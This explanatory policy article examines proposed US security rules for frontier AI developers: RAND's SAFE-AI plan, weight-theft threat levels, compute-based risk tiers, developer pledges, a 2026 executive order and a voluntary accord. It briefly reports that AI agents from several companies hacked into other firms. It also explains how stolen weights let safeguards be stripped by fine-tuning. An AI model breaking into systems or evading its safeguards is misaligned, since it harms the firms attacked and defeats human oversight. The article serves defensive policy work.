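# Government-enforced security standards for developers of high-risk general-purpose AI models

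## What the standards would protect and how a compulsory regime works

Government-enforced security standards for AI developers are legal rules that would require companies building the most capable AI models to protect those models against theft, tampering and misuse. A public body would inspect the companies and punish those that fell short. The United States already regulates nuclear plants, hospitals and electric utilities this way, but it has no such federal regime for AI. Congress was still weighing a long list of measures in August 2026, when the policy group ARI (2026) published a blueprint for a federal law.

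The most detailed public design is SAFE-AI ("Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI"), a hypothetical regime. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, designed it in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* to illustrate what Congress could enact.

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks, from drafting a letter to writing software. A frontier developer is a company building models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, so the companies in this group change as the technology advances. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP here is a total count, not a rate per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed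 by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine doing a million billion operations per second would take roughly 3,200 years to do that many.

### What a thief gets

Training leaves the developer with a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and alter it.

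A stolen copy is valuable because a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, in addition to the cost of data and engineering. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief pays only to run the model. Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure set before training. That is hard to keep secret, because many engineers must know it and an outsider might infer it from the weights. These figures are for older models, but the argument depends only on the gap between training and running costs. The main practical obstacle to theft is that frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes a covert transfer easier to notice.

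A developer also cannot recall a leaked copy. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

A thief who steals the weights can also get around the developer's safeguards. Filters that screen questions and answers, and staff who watch for suspicious accounts, protect only the copy on the developer's servers, so the thief can run the stolen copy without them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on new examples.

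The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, so nobody has to steal them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that users can trivially disable external safeguards on these models and tamper with them at will. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) records many open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to switch safeguards off. One partial remedy is to filter harmful topics out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to release. Recent results suggest that this holds up better than trained refusals, but the same publication calls the techniques for open-weight models immature overall.

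Open-weight models also limit what security rules can achieve. Securing copies of a file that anyone can download is pointless, so RAND left published models out of its analysis. If open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states, guarding closed weights may delay access to a capability more than prevent it permanently. The benefit of that delay depends on how defenders use the time.

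### Theft, tampering and misuse

Theft is a failure of confidentiality, in which someone obtains the weights without permission. Tampering is a failure of integrity, in which an intruder or employee changes the weights or the training data so that the model behaves wrongly while its owner still trusts it. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a corrupted model that produces misleading output while supporting a military operation. Misuse means doing harm with a working model. It requires no break-in, since a paying customer can attempt it through an ordinary account.

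The three overlap. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats the confidentiality and integrity of weights as part of preventing misuse, because a stolen model can be used without supervision. They still call for different defences. For example, isolating the servers that store the weights does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model.

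SAFE-AI aims at all three, but the research it relies on is narrower. RAND's 2024 report covered only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and explicitly excluded the integrity of models and the abuse of legitimate access. A regulator working from these materials would start with fairly developed guidance on preventing theft but much less on the rest.

Security rules also differ from rules on testing how a model behaves. A behavioural evaluation might test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. A penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, checks whether an intruder can reach the weights. A company could do well on one and badly on the other. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which SAFE-AI would turn into a regulator, has so far worked with developers on evaluations before release, as OpenAI's *A blueprint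 for a federal framework* describes. Developers take part by agreement.

The two kinds of rule are connected in one way, because evaluation results can determine how much security a model needs. Google tightened its security after concluding that a version of its Gemini model was close to being able to help users carry out damaging cyberattacks. SAFE-AI would instead trigger security requirements based on training compute, which a regulator can know without testing the model.

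### Five levels of security

"Secure" means little until someone names the attacker. RAND's 2024 report therefore sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, listed 38 ways of getting at weights, and consulted 32 experts about which attackers could manage which. A security level is the protection needed against the corresponding class:

- SL1 can probably stop amateurs, including hobbyists and attackers who try the same trick on everybody.
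- SL2 can probably stop most professional opportunists, who put moderate effort into a target or none in particular.
- SL3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of the top-priority operations of the few most capable states.

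In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a later attempt by others to specify SL5. It draws on RAND's scale, the federal catalogue of security controls and the building rules for rooms that hold classified information. A written standard is a step towards SL5 but is not evidence that any developer has reached it.

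The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also warned that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. SAFE-AI nonetheless roughly targets SL3 and SL4, the middle of the scale, so a legislature adopting the plan would have to turn RAND's guidance into rules that companies can be fined for breaking.

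### How RAND studied compulsory regimes

Mitch and colleagues studied how governments and industries get private firms to spend more on security than they otherwise would. They compared existing American regimes, conducted 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and reviewed the literature. The text refers to seven regimes, but the table that introduces them lists eight, covering chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear reactors, contractors with classified information, defence contractors, cloud providers to the government, health care and payment cards. A later table compares seven and omits FedRAMP, the cloud programme, though the discussion repeatedly draws on it. Mitch and colleagues report conducting the interviews from January to March 2025, but one footnote dates an interview to 4 April.

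The authors acknowledge several limitations. They approached several dozen federal experts, some of whom were reluctant to talk while a new administration was settling in. They spoke to relatively few current employees of AI laboratories, who are best placed to say which rules would work in practice. They looked mainly at the United States. They also caution that some features of the older regimes are political compromises, and they present none of them as best practice.

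The study provides good evidence about how regimes fail. Its most serious limit is that it provides only weak evidence about how much they improve security, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated firms are. Mitch and colleagues could therefore draw no firm conclusion about which regime produces the best security. They could observe whether firms complied with the rules, but a firm can comply with a poor rule and still lose its data.

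### The four elements of a regime

Every regime in the comparison had four parts, and where one was underdeveloped, compliance tended to suffer.

A compulsory regime needs a regulator with legal authority, money and expertise. The electricity industry's reliability body ran voluntary standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. It asked Congress for help, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave it the power to penalise violations. Legal authority is also of little use without staff. At the federal office that enforces health-data rules, the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. Authority can also lapse, and the chemical-plant programme, probably the closest precedent for SAFE-AI, has been unenforceable since its statute expired in 2023.

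A regime's requirements can be prescriptive, specifying which measures a firm must use and how, or outcome-based, specifying the result and leaving the method to the firm. Many regimes mix the two, and some set stricter requirements where the risk is higher. Requirements are harder to set for AI because accepted technical standards for securing models are still immature. SAFE-AI refers to federal standards "when developed".

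Verification is the third part, and self-assessment by firms has a poor record. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. For AI, the inspection tools are also unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked protocols for auditing AI companies among the ten most important tasks in the field. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendation. RAND put the work through independent peer review for that reason.

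Finally, regulators can enforce the standards through fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or public exposure. Regulators in the cases studied used these penalties sparingly. They usually began with a corrective action plan, a dated list of failings that the firm must fix to avoid penalties, and reserved punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

### SAFE-AI and its institutions

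SAFE-AI would combine these four parts for AI. Congress would pass an act requiring developers of high-risk general-purpose models to meet security standards. CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, would become the AI Safety and Security Institute, with power to set requirements, check compliance and impose penalties. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major policy and enforcement decisions. The board would also set the compute thresholds that sort developers into three risk tiers, with the strictest duties for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The department would write the detailed regulations. A Director of AI Security and Compliance would run the enforcement and inspection teams, with a staff of specialists in AI security, cybersecurity, regulation and risk analysis who would also review developers' security plans and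 advise the developers.

The plan is an illustration and has two gaps. The institute would set security requirements and the department would specify the mandated measures, but the plan has no rule for which prevails if they differ. The director would report either to the Secretary of Commerce or to "the Chair of the Commission", a commission mentioned nowhere else in the plan. A bill would have to settle both points. The second matters a good deal because it determines how far a single cabinet member could steer enforcement.

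Staffing is the harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different proposal that would also rely on CAISI, observed that a requirement to assess new models is only as effective as the agency's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. It also counted roughly five frontier laboratories, few enough that government assessors might work faster and more independently than a new private industry of auditors. Mitch and colleagues see the same advantage in small numbers. However, SAFE-AI would lose some of that advantage because its lowest tier has no lower limit. Even developers of small models would have to register and meet a baseline, so the government would have to keep records on many companies besides those five.

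## Deciding whether to make security compulsory

The case for making security compulsory is that a developer weighs the cost of security against its own losses, but much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. Mitch and colleagues found that the agencies and industry bodies behind most of the older regimes believed the market alone would not produce enough security. For AI, the argument has three premises, and a legislator could accept one and doubt the others.

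### The three premises

The first premise is that theft harms outsiders. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, so an attack on one could hurt people with no connection to the company. A thief who used a stolen model to help build a weapon would endanger strangers in the same way. This premise has the least evidence. Mitch and colleagues concede that AI, unlike nuclear power or electricity, has little history to show how a company's security lapse could seriously harm society. The decision therefore depends largely on a legislator's own view of the danger.

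Secondly, the developer bears only part of the loss. After a theft it still has its own copy of the weights. It may lose some of its reputation, and sales to whoever runs the stolen copy, but it does not pay for the harm an attack does to others unless a court makes it. Full liability would shift more of that loss to the developer, although no company can pay out more than it is worth.

The third premise is that rivals who skimp on security gain time. Security measures can slow research, and a developer may skimp on them if it believes its competitors are doing the same. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2024 press report in which former employees of leading laboratories described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish to avoid slowing progress. The former employees' testimony does not measure how much time a developer saves by neglecting security.

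Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the market provides too little security. A legislator also needs reason to think that a government rule would prevent thefts at an acceptable cost, and RAND's limited evidence on the older regimes does little to show that it would.

### A worked example

Suppose a security control costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A theft would cost the firm $2 billion and the public $50 billion. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

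The control is worth $20 million a year to the firm, which is the fall in probability multiplied by the firm's own loss (0.01 × $2 billion). That is $80 million less than the control costs, so a firm that considers only expected profit would decline it. Including the public's loss, the control is worth $520 million a year to society (0.01 × $52 billion), or $420 million after subtracting its cost.

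In general, let *d* be the fall in the yearly chance of theft, *F* the firm's loss, *P* the public's loss and *C* the yearly cost of the control. A rule improves on the firm's own choice when

*d* × *F* < *C* < *d* × (*F* + *P*).

Here that means any cost between $20 million and $520 million a year. Below that range the firm buys the control without a rule, and above it the control costs more than it saves. Changing a single input can reverse the result:

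| Change to the example | Yearly value to the firm | Yearly value to society | Yearly cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $520m | $100m | Firm declines; a rule helps |
| Theft costs the firm $12 billion | $120m | $620m | $100m | Firm buys without a rule |
| Theft costs the public $5 billion | $20m | $70m | $100m | Firm declines; a rule wastes money |
| Control cuts the chance only to 1.9% | $2m | $52m | $100m | Firm declines; a rule wastes money |
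| One payment of $100 million lasts ten years (ignoring interest) | $20m | $520m | $10m | Firm buys without a rule |

The firm would buy the original control without being required to if a theft would cost it more than $10 billion. The control would not be worth its cost to society if the public's loss were below $8 billion. If open-weight models catch up with the stolen model within months of the theft, *P* should count only the extra harm done in that time.

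The effectiveness of the control matters just as much. A control that stops criminals may barely slow an intelligence agency. If most of the danger comes from states, *d* could be tiny even for a control that seems strong.

So far the example leaves out competition. Suppose instead that a theft would cost the firm $15 billion, so the control is worth $150 million a year and the firm would normally buy it. But installing the control also delays the firm's products, and $80 million of yearly profit goes to a faster rival. This raises the control's full cost to $180 million a year, so the firm doesn't buy it. If a rule delayed both companies equally, neither would take the other's customers, and each would be better off with the rule than without it.

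A firm facing only this second problem should welcome a common standard, and an industry agreement might be enough to provide one. The firm in the original example would resist because, whatever its rivals do, the control costs it $80 million a year more than it gains. Someone would have to compel the firm to adopt the control or pay it to do so. A national rule solves the competition problem only among the companies it binds, so developers abroad could still gain from the delay.

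### What developers have already promised

Opponents of compulsion argue that developers already want to protect valuable property and have the money and expertise to do it. The example shows that they are right about firms with enough to lose, which need no rule. The companies' published promises offer a partial test of this argument because they indicate which attackers each company means to stop.

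METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All except that of Naver, a South Korean company, included measures to protect model weights. Most tied stronger protection to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

Many of the promises do not cover attacks by a determined state. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covered state-sponsored programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, which excluded a state that devised a new attack specifically against Anthropic. Microsoft promises to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, while xAI claims its security is enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor". Those promises correspond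 roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale.

Google DeepMind uses levels modelled on RAND's. It recommends only SL2, enough to stop most professional opportunists, for a model that gives significant help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of its research teams.

Some promises are broader but harder to test. The upper security levels in the policy of G42, an Emirati company, are meant to resist state-backed thieves. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which allows it to limit protection because of cost. OpenAI's framework lists practices such as access management and auditing but does not specify which attackers they must stop. Microsoft acknowledges that security for models in its "critical" class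 needs further work and investment.

This pattern fits the externality argument, since developers promise least against the attackers who are most expensive to stop. But it could also arise because nobody yet knows how to stop the most capable states reliably, and the policies don't show which explanation matters more. The policies are better evidence for the premise about rivals. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 and adds that the whole frontier AI field must adopt that level of security, which is what a company would say if it feared that acting alone would put it at a disadvantage.

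Developers can also change their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development when its safeguards, including those protecting model weights, were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding standards, and the paper does not list the cases. The commitments are also no longer wholly voluntary, because a California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But each developer writes its own framework, so it chooses which attackers to plan for.

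Another objection to leaving security to the companies, raised by Mitch and colleagues, is that the companies' policies share no common standard. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft between them draw on at least six sets of guidance, including federal security controls and an accountants' auditing standard. This makes it hard for a customer or legislator to tell which company is best protected.

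### RAND's four options

SAFE-AI is one of four approaches that Mitch and colleagues set out, and the other three are lighter. All four are illustrations.

**Conditions on federal purchasing.** Under a plan called SecureAI Authorization, the White House budget office would require security approval for AI models that federal agencies use. An accredited outside assessor would assess the developer's security, and a federal office would grant an approval lasting perhaps two years. The office could suspend or revoke the approval if the developer failed to fix problems. The government could start sooner than under SAFE-AI because it already has purchasing rules to amend. The plan would also close a gap in the current rules. Agencies can now use some frontier models through approved cloud services, even though the developers do not have to apply the full set of federal controls to the systems where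 they build those models.

Under **industry certification**, developers would form a consortium, the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization, and agree to follow its rules. Outside auditors would check their compliance, and a public register would list the models that passed. The consortium could withdraw a certificate and publicise the failure, but a company could avoid the audits and penalties by not joining. Mitch and colleagues observe that even the industry-led regimes for electricity and payment cards relied for enforcement on government-authorised powers that the AI industry lacks.

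**Voluntary cooperation.** The government would help developers who wanted help. It could work with them on standards, share intelligence about attackers, and give them access to government penetration testing and staff vetting. No developer would have to meet a common standard.

Mitch and colleagues rate the four as follows. In the last column, "high" means a light burden:

| Option | Security achieved | Coverage and compliance | Keeps industry's burden low |
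|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Low |
| Federal purchasing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, informed by the case studies and interviews. Nobody has run any of the four. A second table in the same study lists the burden of industry certification as "moderate", which seems inconsistent with its favourable score here.

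SAFE-AI has the top rating in the security column for setting the highest bar, but its strictest standards aim at roughly SL3 and SL4, while the purchasing plan would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. SAFE-AI's advantage is therefore mainly its reach, since a developer could avoid the purchasing plan's top tier by declining classified work. That tier may also be impossible to meet for now, as RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable in 2024.

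The ratings assume that each scheme works as designed. Government rules can become outdated. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. Government approvals can also be slow. Delays in the federal programme for approving cloud services led some agencies to use services it had not approved, and a purchasing plan built on that programme could face the same problem. Mitch and colleagues add that companies may do the bare minimum under rules they had no part in writing, whereas an industry body might know which measures give the most protection for the money. But an industry body also has reason to set an easy standard. A review of the electricity industry's cybersecurity rules found that they did not fully cover the best practice recommended by a leading standards organisation.

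The firm in the worked example needs another $80 million a year before the control is worth buying. A federal contract would provide this if its profit exceeded $80 million a year and depended on the control. Certification would work if enough customers insisted on it. Free government testing and advice would have to cut the firm's cost from $100 million to below $20 million. SAFE-AI would need penalties that cost a non-compliant firm more than $80 million a year on average, after allowing for the chance that inspectors never catch it. A compulsory rule with weak inspection could therefore change behaviour less than a valuable contract.

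Legislators have good reason to try certification first if they think the main problem is competition between firms. The case for SAFE-AI is stronger if they believe a theft could be catastrophic for the public, because the other options all depend on developers deciding that it is worthwhile to take part.

### The order of June 2026 and the September accord

Federal policy in 2026 has stayed close to the voluntary end of RAND's range. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced on 5 May that CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, had agreed with several leading developers to examine their models before release. On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

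The order directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Much of the rest of the order concerns defending government computers and critical infrastructure. The stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the order does not require developers to secure their weights.

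The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or advance clearance of new models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a security law.

Negotiations over the order show how much resistance even a voluntary scheme can meet. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access, but some industry officials wanted 14. Trump withdrew that draft, partly because of the longer review. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version.

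Security specialists gave it qualified support. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* quotes Diana Kelley of the security company Noma Security, who argued that voluntary schemes work only when they create real accountability. She cited the reporting of software flaws, which matured once companies offered clear channels, deadlines and legal protection for those who reported them. Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell doubted that the government could oversee frontier models alone. He suggested a joint public-private body funded by the laboratories and backed by regulatory authority. This would be closer to the arrangement in electricity than to any of RAND's three lighter options.

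The government intervened in developers' decisions even while the rules were voluntary. ARI reports that in June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6, which ARI calls a de facto licensing scheme. These interventions concerned release, not the protection of weights, and ARI has an interest in presenting them as an argument for legislation. Still, without a statute, the government may pressure developers case by case, which gives them less warning of what it will demand.

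On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after AI agents from several companies had hacked into other firms (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

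Like RAND's certification option, the accord includes outside audits and shared standards, but it has no body that could withdraw a certificate. It sets no penalties and does not say who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

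The accord also has a different focus from SAFE-AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes controls covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the danger that models gain access to other systems in unintended ways. A company could meet those aims and still leave its weights vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. The outside auditor might check for that weakness, but only if someone asks.

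The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The electricity industry took about forty years to make that change. It developed voluntary standards in response to a 1965 power failure that cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, and these became enforceable only after further blackouts, including the grid's largest, in 2003.

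## Measuring training compute and assigning risk tiers

A law that replaced voluntary promises would have to specify which developers it binds and how much each must do. SAFE-AI would use training compute to decide both. The developer would estimate the compute needed to train its model, then register the model through a secure portal, giving the estimate, the type of model and the source of the computing power. The institute would use this information to place the developer in one of three risk tiers. Mitch and colleagues offer the thresholds between tiers only as illustrations.

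The procedure's weakness is that the developer supplies the number that determines its own duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, warns that a policy may fail if each company decides alone whether it is covered, and cites an earlier AI policy in New York as an example. Registration therefore needs a clear method of counting compute and a way for outsiders to check the result.

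### Why compute is the trigger

A legislature could instead sort developers by number of employees, but that would miss small companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and catch large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. It could also use the number of users, which shows how far a model has spread, but only after release. Tests of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring the risk itself, but a developer can run them only on a model it has already trained.

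This delay matters more for security than for most other kinds of regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, by which time someone may have stolen it. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips.

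According to Bommasani and colleagues, compute can also be measured by fairly well-accepted methods, and the companies that run data centres may be able to check the figure. A high threshold affects few companies. Belfield estimated in 2024 that only a few could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year each. Compute's main drawback is that it measures danger only indirectly, and the California report recommends using it, if at all, as a first filter.

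### Two ways to estimate it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed public account of how to count training compute. They explain how the Commission, the EU's executive body, will apply the EU's AI Act. They do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, that enforcement can include fines, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the international law firm Mayer Brown.

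One method starts from the design of the model. For the large language models in common use, training compute *C* is approximately

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses to process each token) and *D* is the number of tokens in training. The six is an approximate count of operations per weight per token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

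Counting only active parameters, rather than all of them, can change a model's risk tier. A dense model uses every weight for every token, and the Commission's version of the formula, which uses the total number of parameters, is meant for dense models. A sparse model uses only a small share of its weights for each token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which falls in SAFE-AI's middle tier. Using the total by mistake would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and put the developer in the top tier.

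The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. The chips would perform about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP in total, passing 10^26 after about 29 days.

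The peak speed used in the calculation should also match the numerical precision used in training. Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic but enters the 16-bit speed could report about half the true figure.

A regulator should ask for both estimates. Because one comes from the model's design and training data and the other from the cluster's records, a developer that understated its training tokens would also have to alter its hardware logs to make the two agree.

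Neither estimate will be exact. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, and asks it to document its assumptions. Near a threshold, this margin could decide the tier. If a developer reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26. SAFE-AI has no rule for such cases. A cautious rule would put a developer in the higher tier whenever the top of its range exceeded the threshold. With a 30 per cent margin and a threshold of 10^26, this would apply to any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^25.

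### SAFE-AI's three tiers

Mitch and colleagues propose these thresholds and duties:

| Tier | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (high risk) | Above 10^26 FLOP | Write a security plan that meets both prescriptive and outcome-based standards and defends against nation-states; undergo regular audits and government penetration tests; report continuously |
| Tier 2 (medium risk) | 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | Write a security plan that meets the baseline prescriptive standards; undergo yearly audits |
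| Tier 3 (low risk) | Below 10^23 FLOP | Register models; meet the baseline prescriptive standards; certify its own compliance |

The next table applies the thresholds to six models. The first four figures come from the 6*ND* formula, and two of them are for unnamed models that the Commission used to test its threshold. The figures for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 3 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models. Belfield gives the same figure for GPT-4.

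| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 | 3 |
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | 3 |
| 600 million parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1 |

The smallest model in the table, with 600 million parameters, is in a higher tier than two much larger models because it was trained on far more text. It is also in the same tier as GPT-4, which took about 150 times as much compute to train.

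Tier 2 covers a thousandfold range of training compute, but all its developers must have a security plan and a yearly audit, whether their model could run on a phone or was among the best in the world when released. The developer of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would not have to meet the outcome-based standards for defending against nation-states, while a competitor that used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about a fifth more, would have to meet them. A legislature could narrow this gap in requirements by dividing Tier 2 at 10^25 FLOP, where the EU's stricter duties start.

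The lower boundary affects the regulator's workload. Shortly before the EU's rules took effect in August 2025, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been. Many of their developers are outside the United States, and some of the models are openly published, so not all would need an American audit. But the number is still far larger than the handful of frontier developers SAFE-AI mainly concerns.

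Tier 3 has no lower limit, so it would cover even hobby projects. A student could train a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens overnight on a single gaming graphics card. That takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 80 million times less than the Tier 1 threshold. Read literally, the plan would require the student to register the model, install the baseline security controls and certify compliance.

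Mitch and colleagues suggest in a footnote that these baseline controls could generally align with SL3 on RAND's scale. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company was then meeting SL3. Requiring hobbyists to meet it would be absurd, and Mitch and colleagues probably did not intend that. Their summary describes the plan as covering only general-purpose models "above risk thresholds", which is hard to reconcile with a tier that starts at zero.

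A bill would need a lower limit, and the Commission's guidelines show one way to set it. They treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's original figure was 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of the smaller models it had looked at were academic or non-profit research projects, and so unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

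The Commission also allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold but is not general-purpose, because it performs only one task. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose.

If Congress copied this definition into SAFE-AI, Tier 3 would be almost empty, because most models below 10^23 FLOP would no longer count as general-purpose. This might be the simplest fix. Tier 3 does little for security, since developers in it check their own compliance, and the government would lose only a register of small models. If Congress wanted the register, it could keep the reporting requirement and drop the security controls.

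The plan also leaves unclear whether tiers apply to models or to companies. Training compute is measured for each model, but SAFE-AI assigns "labs" to tiers. A company with one Tier 1 model and thirty small ones would not know whether all thirty-one need protection from foreign intelligence services. Applying the top tier to the whole company would be wasteful, but applying it only to the servers that hold the large model could let an attacker reach that model through weaker systems nearby. A workable rule would cover the large model and every system with access to its weights.

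### What counts towards the total

The formulas are simple only if everyone agrees on what to put into them. Developers now do a great deal of computation besides the main training run, and SAFE-AI does not say how much of it counts. The European Commission starts from a general rule that developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines then give examples:

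| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
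| Research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training a parent model whose abilities the developer distils into this one | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during training | No |

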